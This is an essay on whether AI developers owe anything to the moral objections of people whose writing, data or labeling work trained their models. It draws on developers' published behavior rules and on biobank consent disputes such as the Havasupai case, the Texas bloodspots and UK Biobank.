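# Should AI models honor the moral objections of the people whose data trained them?

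## Who are the contributors, and what would honoring an objection mean?

AI models such as chatbots, image generators and voice synthesizers learn from data that people produced, including books, web pages, photographs, recordings, medical scans, and the judgments of workers paid to grade a model's answers. A data contributor is anyone whose writing, images, voice, records or labeling work went into training a model, whether or not that person knew. Among contributors who dislike what the models then do, many want payment and some fear exposure, but others think that a particular use, such as planning an air strike or writing propaganda, is wrong and want no part in it. The developer (the company or group that trains a model and sets the rules for its behavior and sale) has to decide whether such an objection binds it. If it does, the objection might limit only which data the developer may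 collect, or also what the finished model may do.

Suppose a developer copied a pacifist's twelve novels from the web, along with millions of other texts, and trained a language model on them. Years later, the novelist reads that an army uses the model to plan operations. She has lost no sales to the model, and nothing private about her has come out. She objects because she believes killing in war is always wrong, and she wants the developer to act on her objection. The developer's options depend partly on how her novels got into the model and what became of them there.

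### From a novel to a model

The developer first collects text, often with programs that copy web pages in bulk (scraping), and removes duplicates and junk. Software then cuts the text into tokens, small units such as syllables that a computer can represent as numbers. A California State Assembly document describes the training that follows. A neural network receives a sequence of tokens and predicts the next one. When the prediction is wrong, the training program calculates the error and adjusts the strengths of the network's connections. It repeats this until the network can reliably emulate the human work in its data. Engineers call these strengths weights. A large model has billions of them, and they are what the developer keeps when training ends.

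If *w* is the full list of weights and *L*(*w*, *x*) is the error on a passage *x*, one step of training replaces *w* with *w* − η∇*L*(*w*, *x*), where ∇*L* points in the direction in which the error rises fastest and η is a small number that keeps the step short. A sentence from the novelist's third book therefore changes a vast number of weights by tiny amounts. In practice, the program averages the error over a large batch of passages, so the step that uses her sentence also reflects recipes and court filings, and the next batch changes the same weights again. The final weights equal the starting weights plus the sum of all the steps, but subtracting her share would not undo her novels' effect, because each step depends on the weights left by earlier steps. Without her novels, every later step would have been slightly different. The finished model therefore contains no file of hers that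 the developer could delete or return.

Her work can still leave a trace. Models memorize some passages, especially ones that occur many times in the data. The European Audiovisual Observatory, a Council of Europe body, reports that a court ordered OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, to stop reproducing nine song lyrics, both in the model and in its outputs. Simple prompts had been enough to produce the lyrics, and the court held the company liable for that. Most pages of most novels are probably not recoverable in the way these famous lyrics were.

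Training on prediction alone produces a program that will continue any text in any manner, helpful or vile. The developer therefore trains it further, on much smaller sets of sample conversations and on ratings that reward some answers over others. Much of the behavior a customer would notice, such as declining to explain how to build a bomb, comes from this stage. At deployment the developer adds standing instructions, filters and terms of use, and chooses its customers. The novelist's books were used in the first stage, and the decisions she objects to were made in later ones. Her prose may have helped the model write good English, but it had little or no effect on whether the model answers an army's questions.

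### Five routes into the data

Scraped authors and artists, like the novelist, published their work for readers and viewers, and many learned about the training only afterwards. App users who opted in agreed to something by ticking a box or accepting a setting, but they seldom had a particular use in mind. Research donors gave tissue, scans or health records to a study or a biobank (a store of samples and records for future research), usually to help medicine. Paid labelers tag images, write sample answers and rate outputs. They know they are working on AI, but their employer may not tell them whose model it is or what the buyer wants it for. People who appear in others' data, such as a bystander in a photograph, the patient in a doctor's notes or the former husband in a memoir, handed over nothing and never had a chance to refuse.

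How much contributors agreed to and how much they influenced the model's behavior are separate matters. A labeler's ratings are used directly in the stage of training that shapes behavior, while a person in the background of a photograph changes almost nothing. If contributors' say over behavior depended on their influence, labelers would come first and novelists close to last, but if it depended on never having agreed, the order would nearly reverse. Anyone who argues that contributors have such a say must therefore specify which fact about them justifies it, and an argument that works for one group may fail for another.

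### Objections, complaints and claims

A moral objection is opposition to a use because the objector thinks it is wrong. People often raise one alongside complaints about pay, privacy or competition, and one way to separate them is to ask what would settle each. A fee settles a complaint about pay, and deleting a home address may settle one about privacy. A novelist who fears cheap imitations of her books would be content if the model stopped producing them. None of these remedies would satisfy the pacifist, who would find it worse to be given a share of the army's fees.

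The Trichordist's *Human Made, Human Paid* (2026) describes a campaign in which the American Federation of Musicians demands consent, credit and compensation from the record labels that license recordings to AI companies. The demand for consent goes beyond money, since a musician who may reject an AI use may reject it on any ground, including a moral one. But the dispute is about who has the authority to license a performance and who gets paid for it. The union could win all three demands and still leave unsettled whether a musician who sold a recording may later object to what a model does with it.

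A sincere moral objection can matter in two ways. It may give the developer a reason to do something, or it may be a claim on the developer, who would wrong the objector by ignoring it without sufficient justification. If the novelist's argument against war is sound, it gives the developer a reason to avoid working with armies, but it would give the same reason if a bus driver had made it. A developer that weighed the argument badly would be mistaken about war but would not have wronged the novelist in particular.

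If she has a claim, then unlike the bus driver, she can demand an answer, and perhaps a remedy, on her own behalf. A developer might still override her claim to help a country under invasion, and might be right to do so, but it would owe her an explanation. A claim is therefore much weaker than a veto, and contributors could still have claims even if no developer could run a business under millions of vetoes.

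Suppose the developer wants to honor her objection. It has several options:

- It could leave her novels out of the data for its next model.
- It could try to remove their influence from the present model, a technique that engineers call unlearning.
- It could refuse certain customers, in this case armies.
- It could change the model's behavior, so that the model declines to plan military operations whoever asks.
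- It could give contributors a say, for instance through a vote or a steward who negotiates for them, and act on the result.

One writer among millions has hardly any effect on a large model, so the model would plan the army's operations about as well if her novels were left out or their influence removed. Either step would end her part in the killing, which may be all she objects to. But if she objects to the killing itself, removal achieves nothing, and she needs the developer to turn the army away or change the model. Every pacifist who never published a word wants that too. The more her objection concerns the war itself, the harder it is to see why having written the novels should give it more weight. This is the main difficulty for anyone who holds that contributors have a claim on model behavior.

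We can test whether a proposed rule for a model depends on contributors' objections by asking whether it would be justified even if no contributor had objected. A rule against helping to poison a reservoir would be, because it protects the people who drink the water, even if every contributor were indifferent to poisoning. An objection may still have helped by alerting the developer to a danger it had missed, but then the objection is evidence of the danger, and the danger justifies the rule. If a rule would not be justified without the objection, somebody still has to show that the objection alone is enough to justify it.

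### Creators and third parties in the developers' rulebooks

Two large developers publish long documents on how their models should behave and use them in training, so any existing provision for contributors might appear there. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) has one rule about creators, a single sentence that requires the model to "respect creators, their work, and their intellectual property rights" while striving to help the user. OpenAI put the rule at the root level, the document's highest level of authority, so neither users nor the businesses that build products on the model can switch it off. In one of two examples, the model declines to print the full lyrics of a song still in copyright but offers to discuss their themes. In the other, it declines to get around the paywall on a news article.

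Both examples concern property. The novelist might argue that the sentence lists creators and their work separately from their intellectual property rights, so respect for a creator includes respect for her conscience. The wording allows that reading, but neither the rule nor its examples explain how the model should act on it. OpenAI is cautious even about ownership. Under its rule on transforming sensitive text that a user supplies, the model should assume that the user has the right to supply it. The rule leaves reports of unauthorized content to other systems, partly because the model will often lack the context to decide. If a model cannot determine from a conversation who owns a text, it is even less likely to determine what the author would have thought of the task.

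The lyrics rule shows that a model's behavior can depend on the will of someone outside the conversation. If a song's publisher licenses it, the model no longer has that reason to refuse to print the words. Gizmodo reported that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, accepted a similar limit after music publishers sued, agreeing to stop Claude from putting out copyrighted lyrics. In both cases the publisher's refusal counts because the publisher owns the lyrics, whether it withholds them out of greed or on principle. The pacifist can use the precedent to show that developers are able to honor an outsider's refusal. For her own refusal to count in the same way, she would need a right over the army's use of the model that resembles a publisher's right over a lyric, but an army that asks for a supply plan is not copying her novels.

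Other parts of the document come closer to her concerns, but the test applies to them too. OpenAI commits to never letting its models facilitate war crimes, genocide or mass surveillance, and forbids them to help manipulate the political views of chosen groups. A pacifist would welcome the first commitment, but it would be just as well founded if no writer had ever complained. The document also forbids the model to give out private information about people, even if that information is already online. This protects many people who appear in others' data, whether or not they object or even know about it.

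OpenAI has since revised the Model Spec more than once. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) mention August 2026 changes on teenagers, false premises and the limits of a model's abilities. On October 29, 2026, the company reorganized the document around five values, explaining in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that models need good judgment in situations their instructions do not explicitly address. The fifth value, care, includes attending to the circumstances of those affected, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Neither OpenAI's summary of the August changes nor Newsroom America's summary of the October changes mentions a change to the rule on creators. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the October text with its predecessor and judged the two similar in philosophy and practice,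 with the red lines unchanged.

A contributor could try to base her objection on the new value of care, but she would first have to show that the army's use of the model affects her, which is the point in dispute. She could also write to OpenAI, with the same standing as the bus driver. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company is asking the public where they disagree with the balance it has struck.

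Contributors have no place in the order of authority either. OpenAI ranks its own rules first, then the instructions of businesses that build on the model, then those of users, and by default it gives no authority to quoted text. If the novelist had printed a notice in her books forbidding military use, and a soldier pasted that page into a chat, the notice would have no authority over the answer.

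A distinction in *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's statement of the values and behavior it intends for its models, fits her case better. The model should act on behalf of its principals, such as the businesses that build on Claude and their users, and give weight to their instructions. For others, such as third parties in a conversation, it should give weight to their interests. The novelist is plainly not a principal, so "do not work for armies" has no force as an instruction from her. Whether she belongs to the second group is less clear. The phrase "such as" leaves room for people outside the conversation, but she is very far removed from it. Askell and colleagues mention the human text in Claude's training when explaining why they expect the model to reason with human concepts, but they derive no duty to the writers from it. The document also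 covers only Anthropic's general-access models, and the company has some specialized models that do not fully fit it.

If her interests count, the model or its developer would have to weigh them against those of the people the model serves. But the army's use of the model takes no money from her, reveals nothing about her and puts her in no danger. Her only stake is her conviction that the use is wrong, and a developer could reasonably ask whether that is an interest or only an opinion about other people's affairs.

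## Can a use that does people no harm still wrong them?

People who give tissue to medical research can be in much the same position as the novelist. A study that uses a donor's sample will not injure her, and it should not reveal who she is, because the biobank removes her name before sending the sample to a laboratory. She may still care a great deal about what the study is for. A woman who believes that abortion is killing, for instance, may not want her cells to help improve abortion methods. Tom Tomlinson, an ethicist at Michigan State University, and his colleagues call this a non-welfare interest, meaning a moral, religious or cultural stake in what others do with a donation, apart from any risk to the donor.

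In *The moral concerns of biobank donors* (2016), De Vries, Tomlinson and colleagues argue that US research rules neglect such interests because the rules exist to protect people from harm. *Understanding the Public's Reservations about Broad Consent and Study-By-Study Consent* (2016), also by De Vries, Tomlinson and colleagues, explains that the rules covered research on human subjects, and that a study of de-identified samples had no human subject under the regulations then in force. Once a review board had confirmed this, it had no duty to ask whether the donors would have found the study abhorrent. Many biobanks asked for blanket consent to any future use they approved, on the ground that nothing in a later study could affect the donors.

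### The Havasupai and the Texas bloodspots

The Havasupai are a tribe of about 650 people who live at the bottom of the Grand Canyon. By the late 1980s they had so much diabetes that many had to leave the canyon for dialysis, and one of them, Rex Tilousi, asked an anthropologist at Arizona State University for help. The anthropologist brought in a geneticist, Therese Markow. *NYTs Article on Havasupai Settlement* (2010), a New York Times report reprinted on the law blog Turtle Talk, describes what followed. Roughly 100 members gave blood between 1990 and 1994, after signing a form that described the research as a study of "the causes of behavioral/medical disorders." Markow, who also had a grant for schizophrenia research, looked at genes relevant to schizophrenia and alcoholism as well as to diabetes. She found little, and the blood stayed in a university freezer.

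In 2003 Carletta Tilousi, one of the donors, attended a graduate student's doctoral presentation and asked whether he had permission to use the blood. A university investigation then found two dozen articles that used the samples. One reported a high degree of inbreeding. Another suggested that the tribe's ancestors had crossed the Bering Sea, whereas the Havasupai traditionally hold that they originated in the canyon and are its guardians. Markow said that she had permission for wider studies and had done good science. According to Stanford Law School's *The Havasupai Case and How to Make Consent Forms Better*, the wording of the form would have allowed those studies. But a form is only one part of what people agree to, and the donors believed they were helping to find a cure for diabetes.

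Some of the donors' complaints were about ordinary harm. The tribe's vice chairman feared that the migration research could weaken the tribe's rights to its land. The *Plaintiffs-Appellants' Opening Brief* (Flores, Hanlon and colleagues, 2008) summarizes notices of claim in which donors said they were now afraid to go to the health clinic and worried about the violation of their religious beliefs. A federal judge let their claims for emotional distress, negligence and civil rights violations go forward. The brief's list of surviving claims does not include lack of informed consent or conversion (treating another person's property as one's own). The donors could therefore sue more easily over their distress at learning of the use than over the use itself.

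No court ever decided whether the research had wronged the Havasupai. In *Havasupai Tribe v. Arizona Board of Regents* (Johnsen, 2008), the state courts dealt with a rule about how to notify a public body of a claim. In April 2010 the university's regents settled, paying $700,000 to 41 members of the tribe and returning the 151 remaining samples. As Mello and Wolf observed in *The Havasupai Indian Tribe Case* (2010), the settlement left open what counts as adequate consent for stored samples. De Vries and colleagues write that the tribe arguably would not have been harmed if it had never learned of the schizophrenia research.

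Texas pricks each newborn's heel to test for birth defects, and until 2002 it threw the blood cards away after a short time. It then began to keep them for research without telling parents or asking for their consent. In 2009 a group of parents sued in *Beleno v. Texas Department of State Health Services*, alleging unlawful seizure and violations of privacy (O'Hara, 2025). The department settled that December and agreed to destroy the collection.

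Privacy advocates tried to save the samples. The plaintiffs offered to void the settlement if the state would ask parents for consent electronically, but the department never took up the idea. In February 2010, the Texas Tribune's *DNA Deception* (2010) revealed that the department had given 800 bloodspots to an Armed Forces laboratory between 2003 and 2007 for a DNA database meant to identify missing persons and solve old crimes. The department replied that nobody could link the spots to a particular person and that its intentions were good. The plaintiffs withdrew their offer, and in early March the state burned more than five million samples (Texas Tribune, *DNA Destruction*, 2010).

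The Tribune reported no injury to any child whose blood went to the military laboratory. The laboratory's involvement still seems to have mattered to people who had been ready to let medical research continue. Bob Deuell, a physician and state senator who had tried to save the samples, said he knew the cause was lost when he heard about the military. But the same news revealed another concealment, and the parents may have been reacting to that as much as to the use. Some of them also feared for their privacy. So neither dispute clearly shows people objecting to a use that did them no harm, and lawsuits are little evidence of how the people who never sued would have felt.

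### What people say they would refuse

In June 2014 Tomlinson's group put the question to a national sample of US adults. The group published the first results in *Moral concerns and the willingness to donate to a research biobank* (Tomlinson, De Vries and colleagues, 2015), and De Vries and colleagues analyzed them further the next year. The sample came from a standing panel of about 55,000 adults, which a survey firm had recruited by picking home addresses at random. Of the 2,654 panel members contacted, 1,599 (60.2%) gave usable answers.

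Respondents read about a fictional biobank whose committee would check that each study was well designed, protected privacy and would help society. They then rated their agreement, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 6 (strongly agree), with a statement that they would donate tissue and medical information for any research the biobank allowed, without further consent. The researchers counted ratings of 4 and above as willing. Next they told respondents that some research might conflict with donors' religious, cultural or philosophical beliefs. For each of seven possible uses, they asked whether respondents would still give blanket consent "even if" researchers might use their samples that way.

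| Possible use of the sample | Willing to donate |
|---|---|
| Any study the biobank allows (baseline) | 68% |
| Making stem cells with the donor's genetic code | 70.1% |
| Growing human organs in pigs for transplant | 64.2% |
| Tracing the evolution and origins of ethnic groups | 64.0% |
| Finding genes for violence, which might increase prejudice | 58.1% |
| Making vaccines against new biological weapons, for which the government might develop weapons of its own | 56.5% |
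| Developing patents and profits for companies | 55.2% |
| Developing safer and more effective abortion methods | 49.5% |

Every figure except the one for stem cells differed significantly from the baseline. Of the 1,083 people who were willing at first, 762 (70.4%) became unwilling in at least one scenario.

It is easy to read too much into that last number, because each person had seven chances to refuse. If every willing respondent had a 16% chance of carelessly answering below the midpoint on each question, about 70% of them would have done so at least once. Some scenarios also mix moral objections with other concerns. A donor who dislikes company profits may be complaining about pay, and prejudice against an ethnic group is a harm. Telling people that research might offend their beliefs could also have prompted some of them to look for an offense.

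But carelessness cannot explain the pattern of answers. After adjusting for other differences, De Vries and colleagues found that people who thought abortion should always be illegal had about one eleventh the odds of agreeing in the abortion scenario, compared with people who thought it should always be legal. Worry about privacy strongly predicted refusal at baseline but had almost no association with refusal in the abortion or violence scenarios. This is good evidence that at least some of the objections were not really about privacy. Refusals over patents and bioweapons were spread across the political spectrum.

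Two of the same researchers had earlier helped run an online experiment with 1,276 people from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. Between 85% and 89% were willing to donate before hearing of any moral concern, but their willingness fell as they learned more. Research for profit or for assessing insurance risks put them off more than reproductive research did. Most wanted to hear about such uses before donating, but far fewer wanted to consent to each study.

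A newer survey concerns brain organoids, small lumps of tissue, grown from human stem cells, that resemble parts of a brain. Kataoka, Koike and Sawai (2025), in *Japanese attitudes toward cell donation in human brain organoid research*, questioned 326 people in December 2022, 91% of whom had never heard of organoids. When asked whether they would give cells to an institution whose researchers would decide how to use them and might make organoids, 15% were willing, 36% were not and 37% said it depended. Of the 74 people who refused and gave reasons, 34 wanted an explanation of the research, 22 disliked not knowing what would become of their cells, 19 did not want to leave the decision to researchers, and only four mentioned a risk to themselves.

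The survey had no comparison group that wasn't told about organoids, so some of the 36% might have refused open-ended consent for anything. Kataoka and colleagues also report contrary evidence from interviews with 67 people in the United States, who all accepted broad consent for organoid research with a medical purpose. All of them had already donated cells for organoid research or were guardians of people who had.

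### From an interest to a wrong

Suppose the surveys are roughly right about what people mind. An argument that harmless uses can wrong them needs three premises:

1. People have non-welfare interests in what others do with things that came from them.
2. A use can set back such an interest without the person's knowledge and without harming her in any other way.
3. Anyone who sets back such an interest without sufficient justification wrongs the person who has it.

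The argument may prove too much, since people have strong feelings about many things that are none of their business. Healey (2017), in *Interests, Wrongs, and the Injury Hypothesis*, imagines someone claiming that a man wrongs a stranger on another continent by singing a nursery rhyme, because the stranger has an interest in his not singing it. Healey argues that calling this an interest explains nothing unless we can see how the singing makes the stranger's life go worse. A survey finding that 36% of people objected to nursery rhymes would not show us how.

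A donor, unlike the stranger, can object to her own part in a use. The woman who opposes abortion may want there to be fewer abortions, but she also wants not to help bring them about, and whether she helps is part of how her own life goes. The survey questions fit this narrower interest well. The researchers asked people whether they would supply their own tissue, and someone could refuse while thinking that the research should be legal and that others were free to supply theirs. Limiting non-welfare interests to one's own part in a use excludes most meddlers. It also gives objectors less, because a donor's interest in not taking part is satisfied once her sample leaves the study, even if the study continues with everybody else's. For the pacifist novelist, the equivalent would be leaving her books out of the next model while the army went on using it.

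It seems that a use can set back this interest even if the person never finds out. If the wrong to the Havasupai consisted only of the anger and hurt that followed when Carletta Tilousi walked into the presentation in 2003, the best way to respect donors would be to keep them ignorant. Texas officials came close to doing so. In 2006, when a university wanted to issue a press release about storing the bloodspots, one official wrote that it would most likely generate only negative publicity, and the department asked the university to drop it. If distress were the whole wrong, that official was protecting parents from an injury, but it is more natural to think that he was helping to hide an injury they had already suffered.

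Healey discusses an example from the legal philosopher Arthur Ripstein. While you are out, a man lets himself into your house without damaging the lock, naps in your bed in clean pajamas and a hairnet, and leaves no trace. He has done you no harm, but almost everyone agrees that he has wronged you. The example establishes that an act can wrong someone without harming them. It helps less in deciding which uses of data wrong people this way, because everyone accepts that your bed is yours to control, while control over the use of data is in dispute.

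The claim that people are wronged by having their interests set back needs the most revision. If the napper sets back no interest of yours, a theory that ties every wrong to a setback cannot explain why he wrongs you. The philosopher David Owens proposed that people also have an interest in its being wrong to use their property without permission. Healey replies that this merely relabels what we wanted to explain. He prefers to loosen the tie between interests and wrongs, and he illustrates how with T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, which says that an act is wrong if principles that no one could reasonably reject would forbid it. On this view, interests matter when we choose the principles. Your interests in privacy and autonomy give you good reason to reject a principle that lets strangers use your bed, so you can legitimately expect them to stay out of it. The napper violates that expectation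 even when he sets back none of your interests.

The third premise can be rewritten roughly as follows: a person is wronged when someone breaks a principle that her interests, weighed against everyone else's, entitle her to insist on. Blood donors have strong reason to reject a principle that allows scientists to collect blood for one stated purpose and then use it for any other without telling them. Under that principle, donors could never rely on what a scientist told them or keep out of projects they abhor. Asking them again, or at least telling them at the start, would hinder research, but usually not by much. A principle that forbids singing whenever a stranger objects is much harder to justify, because it would burden everyone who sings in order to spare the stranger a feeling he could avoid by minding his own business. The stranger is therefore not entitled to insist on it, even if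 his feelings are as intense as any donor's.

The survey shows that the possible uses of a donation matter to many people's decisions about whether to donate. De Vries and colleagues argue from this that donors who agree without hearing of such uses have not given truly informed consent, though that conclusion applies only where somebody asks for consent. The percentages do not establish what anyone is owed, and the roughly 45% who would refuse to donate for patents do not have a claim against drug companies just because they would refuse.

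Surveys can also show how much protection people want when it burdens others. In the 2014 survey, 44% found blanket consent unacceptable and 43% found a rule requiring consent for every study unacceptable, while fewer people rejected the options in between. Researchers have a legitimate stake too. David Karp, a medical scientist who had studied consent for DNA research, asked in the Times report whether laboratories would have to build "some massive database of people's wishes." Markow argued that progress often comes from studies with no obvious bearing on the disease in question. The burden on laboratories and the possible loss of progress count in choosing the principle, and a large enough medical benefit might justify a use that donors dislike.

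Kataoka and colleagues go further in the donors' favor, holding that researchers must respect even unfounded concerns, such as the mistaken belief that an organoid might inherit its donor's memories. That seems right for the decision to donate, since nobody has a right to a stranger's cells and a potential donor may refuse for a bad reason or none. It is less convincing for stopping work already under way, when other people would suffer for the donor's mistake. People's answers can also shift once they know more. In the Japanese survey, 78 people said they would not give cells for organoid research, but when the researchers listed particular purposes, such as developing treatments, only 34 of the 326 rejected them all.

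### From blood to books

Blood comes from the body and has deep spiritual meaning to the Havasupai, while few people feel that way about a restaurant review they once posted. But the findings that hurt the tribe, on inbreeding and on its origins, could have come from a file of genetic data without anyone touching the blood again. De Vries and colleagues see no reason why moral concerns about specimens would not extend to data, and they criticize a then-proposed US rule change that would have required consent for research on de-identified specimens but not on de-identified data. Their point applies most easily to medical scans and records. None of these researchers asked about essays or photographs, so applying the percentages to text would be a guess. A novel may even be more closely tied to its author's convictions than her blood is, because she chose to express them in it.

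Removing names makes less difference than developers might hope. The Texas department's assurance that nobody could identify the children answered a privacy complaint but not the objection to military use. A developer who told the novelist that her name appears nowhere in the weights would also leave her objection unanswered. Blending her work with other people's makes more difference. An anonymous sample in a DNA database can remain a separate record, which a laboratory could delete. The novels have left only tiny adjustments scattered among those from millions of other texts, so it is harder to say that she is taking part in what the army does with the model.

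The Havasupai case was so strong because of the researchers' relationship with the tribe. They came to the village, asked for blood, spoke of diabetes and relied on the tribe's trust. Nearly all of this is also true when a hospital asks patients for scans to study cancer and then supplies the scans to train a model for some other purpose. Labelers have an employer who could tell them what the work is for, and app users have at least a company that asked them something, but a novelist whose work is scraped has never dealt with the scraper.

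The Texas parents' case shows that people can object without having given anything. The state took the blood for a test and kept it without asking, which seems, if anything, to make their complaint stronger. But they objected largely to the taking and keeping, and the remedies in both disputes concerned the samples. Arizona returned blood, and Texas burned it, except for at least 8,800 samples that the department no longer had, as the Texas Tribune later reported. The reported terms of the Havasupai settlement did not include withdrawing the articles.

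A contributor who wants control over a model's behavior is asking for more than those families got. The research donor can at least point to a purpose that somebody stated and then ignored, but the novelist published her books for anyone to read and never told her readers that any use was off limits.

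## Does consent or open publication settle the matter?

A developer can try to dismiss a moral objection with two quick replies. It can tell the app user, the research donor and the labeler that they agreed, and the novelist that she put her books where anyone could read them. If these replies are sound, contributors waived their objections before raising them, and nobody needs to work out whether the objections were ever claims on the developer.

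### Four kinds of consent

Consent makes it permissible to do what would otherwise wrong someone. *Consent and its discontents* (Barn, 2025) quotes the legal philosopher Heidi Hurd, who wrote that consent turns "a trespass into a dinner party." But an invitation to dinner doesn't allow the guest to move in, and how much a contributor's consent permits likewise depends on what she agreed to.

| Kind of consent | What the person agrees to | What a new use requires |
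|---|---|---|
| Specific | One described study or product | Fresh consent |
| Broad | A described area, such as health research, with oversight | A decision by the overseers that the use falls within the area |
| Blanket | Any future use | Nothing |
| Continuing | Uses as they come up | Asking her again, or telling her and letting her refuse |

Broad consent differs from blanket consent, though people often confuse the two. Van Gils-Schmidt, Hinrichsen and colleagues (2025), in *Critical consideration towards broad consent by patient experts*, point out that broad consent usually has limits, such as a ban on commercial use, and safeguards, such as an ethics committee and a right to withdraw. A pacifist who gave broad consent to research on speech disorders could still complain if an army used her recordings, whereas blanket consent would have covered that use.

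Van Gils-Schmidt and colleagues interviewed 22 members and representatives of German patient organizations, mostly for rare or chronic diseases. These people have much to gain from shared data, and 12 spoke in favor of broad consent. But most did not want to agree without knowing the purpose, course or outcome of the research. One member was reluctant to release data "for all eternity with an unknown destination," and a representative wanted consent to lapse unless renewed every five years. The researchers propose a compromise in which patients agree to an area of research, learn through an app which studies use their data, and can withdraw from some or all of them. A developer could offer a similar system to its labelers and app users, but it has no way to reach bystanders in photographs.

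Consent can be invalid even when someone has signed an agreement. Barn takes three possible defects from the philosopher Alan Wertheimer. The first is coercion, often understood as a threat to make someone worse off than she is now, or than she has a right to be. The second is a lack of competence, because of youth or mental incapacity. The third is deception, which can include failing to disclose something important. Wertheimer objects to deception because it stops a person from deciding whether an act serves her interests or fits her values. By that reasoning, a hospital that hides a military use from a pacifist patient may have invalidated her consent even if the use could never hurt her, because she needed to know about it to act on her non-welfare interests.

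However, nobody can disclose everything. Barn reports the philosopher Onora O'Neill's view that genuine consent requires giving patients control over how much they are told and over what others may do, rather than overwhelming them with information and boxes to tick. A hospital might therefore offer a short leaflet, then a longer one, then a conversation. O'Neill also observes that people always consent to an act under some description, so if the description misleads them, they have not agreed to the act that follows.

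### What UK Biobank's volunteers agreed to

UK Biobank holds the genetic data, health records and survey answers of half a million British volunteers. It chose broad consent, probably because contacting all of them about every project would have cost too much. The volunteers gave permission for "health-related research purposes" on a form that mentioned preventing, diagnosing and treating illness and promoting health throughout society. UK Biobank explained in a leaflet that approved researchers could include people in "commercial companies looking for new treatments."

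Barn argues that these documents led volunteers to think the research was about treating disease, although UK Biobank could approve many other uses. It gave access to insurance firms that were training algorithms to predict risk, and to ancestry-testing companies such as 23andMe. It had written in the leaflet that insurers and employers would not receive "any individual's information." That was accurate, because insurers got no data on identifiable people, but a reader could easily have concluded that insurers would get no data at all. The public protested when a newspaper reported the insurers' access in 2023. Volunteers had been free to ask for more information, as O'Neill recommends, but Barn replies that they would have had to imagine the insurers' studies themselves before they could ask about them.

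UK Biobank answered that its volunteers had agreed to health-related research in the public interest by commercial organizations of all types, and that measuring disease risk is such research. This is a fair reading of the form, which mentions prevention. Barn also has no survey of what the volunteers understood, and infers it from the wording and the outcry. But when UK Biobank consulted people on its draft rules, some raised concerns about research by the insurance industry. UK Biobank still left this use out of its examples, so it is in a poor position to blame volunteers for being surprised.

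Barn's other main example began in 2015, when a researcher obtained data to study the genetics of complex traits, including height and cognitive ability. The researcher later co-founded Genomic Prediction, a US company that scores embryos during fertility treatment, and colleagues trained a predictor of several traits on almost the entire UK Biobank cohort. Genomic Prediction now screens only for disease, saying that height and cognitive ability are too controversial. A second company, Heliospect Genomics, gained access to the data in 2023. Undercover investigators found it claiming that its methods could add "more than six IQ points" to a future child's IQ.

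This is a case of dual use, since the same research serves both an accepted and an objectionable purpose. Barn considers screening embryos for intelligence harmful, partly because of its links with eugenics, while some philosophers defend it. The argument about consent does not depend on who is right, because a volunteer who signed up to help treat illness did not agree to help parents select embryos for intelligence. It is harder to say how far the terms of consent extend to later users of the research. If UK Biobank's researchers had only published a finding, and a stranger had used it to build a product, the volunteers could hardly claim that their consent form bound the stranger. A predictor trained on the volunteers' records is more closely tied to them than such a product, though it need not contain any one volunteer's record, and a language model is related to the people whose data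 trained it in the same way.

UK Biobank also replies that consent is not its legal basis for processing volunteers' data, although they consented to take part and to the use of their samples. Under the UK's version of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), Europe's main privacy law, it relies on "legitimate interests" and on the public interest in health and research, so a volunteer's misunderstanding would not make the processing unlawful. Barn accepts this but points out that UK Biobank wrote its forms before the GDPR, in language that could lead people to believe they were authorizing the use of their data. At most, the reply shows that UK Biobank didn't need their consent to process the data. Because it asked for consent, it still had to describe the research honestly. Similarly, a photographer may not need permission to take pictures of a street, but he deceives the residents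 if he asks them to pose for a tourist brochure when he works for a debt collector.

UK Biobank volunteers can withdraw at any time and for any reason, but the biobank lists projects after approving them, and volunteers can act on an objection only if they notice the project. Volunteers who lose mental capacity can no longer withdraw at all. Withdrawal also cannot undo a finished study. Suppose researchers have published the average height of 500,000 volunteers, and a woman 10 centimeters taller than the average withdraws. Leaving her out would barely change the result, lowering the average by about 0.00002 centimeters. Other scientists would already have built on the study, and some would still hold copies of the data. Her withdrawal can, however, keep her out of the next study.

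### Can anyone consent to the training of a general-purpose model?

Giada Pistilli and Bruna Trevelin, who work at the AI company Hugging Face, doubt that consent can do its usual job when the product is a generative model. Pistilli and Trevelin (2025), in *Can AI be Consentful?*, argue roughly as follows:

1. Informed consent requires people to understand and agree to particular uses of their data.
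2. A generative model can produce endless outputs, in contexts that nobody can list beforehand.
3. So people can consent to the initial use of their data in training, but not meaningfully to what the model goes on to produce.

In one hypothetical case, a voice actor records speech for a system that narrates audiobooks. The same model could later imitate the actor endorsing a politician or spouting hate speech.

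The first premise is too strong, because people give valid consent to open-ended things all the time. A couple who marry cannot foresee the next forty years, and a patient who agrees to surgery cannot foresee every complication, but they know they are accepting uncertainty. If a developer told a contributor plainly that it would train a general-purpose model and sell it to any lawful customer, including armies, she could give valid blanket consent without being able to predict a single output. The argument rules out only specific consent to each output, which nobody needs to agree to an area of use or to a gamble. The voice actor's complaint is that the actor permitted audiobooks and the developer or its customer went beyond that. This complaint doesn't depend on the use being unforeseeable either, since anyone can foresee that a cloned voice might endorse a politician.

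The comparison with surgery also counts against developers. A patient accepts the risk of unforeseen events, but she has not agreed to whatever the surgeon later decides to do. A surgeon who removed a healthy kidney for somebody else's benefit could not defend it by saying that operations are unpredictable. Selling a model to an army is also a decision, and the developer knows the intended use when it makes the sale. It could at least tell the contributors it can reach, and it isn't excused from telling them because nobody foresaw the sale when they handed over their data.

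Older consent terms may also permit more today than their signers had reason to expect. *Training Data Governance for Brain Foundation Models* (Hanley, Yeh and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of brain recordings. To train older models, experts had to label each stretch of a recording "seizure" or "non-seizure," so the data were useful mainly for detecting seizures. A newer model learns from unlabeled recordings, much as a language model learns from text, and developers can then adapt it to many tasks. Hanley and colleagues imagine a surveillance firm that downloads such a model and uses it to track employees' stress and attention. The limits of the technology gave some protection to patients who agreed to "future research" decades ago, but their consent forms did not include that protection.

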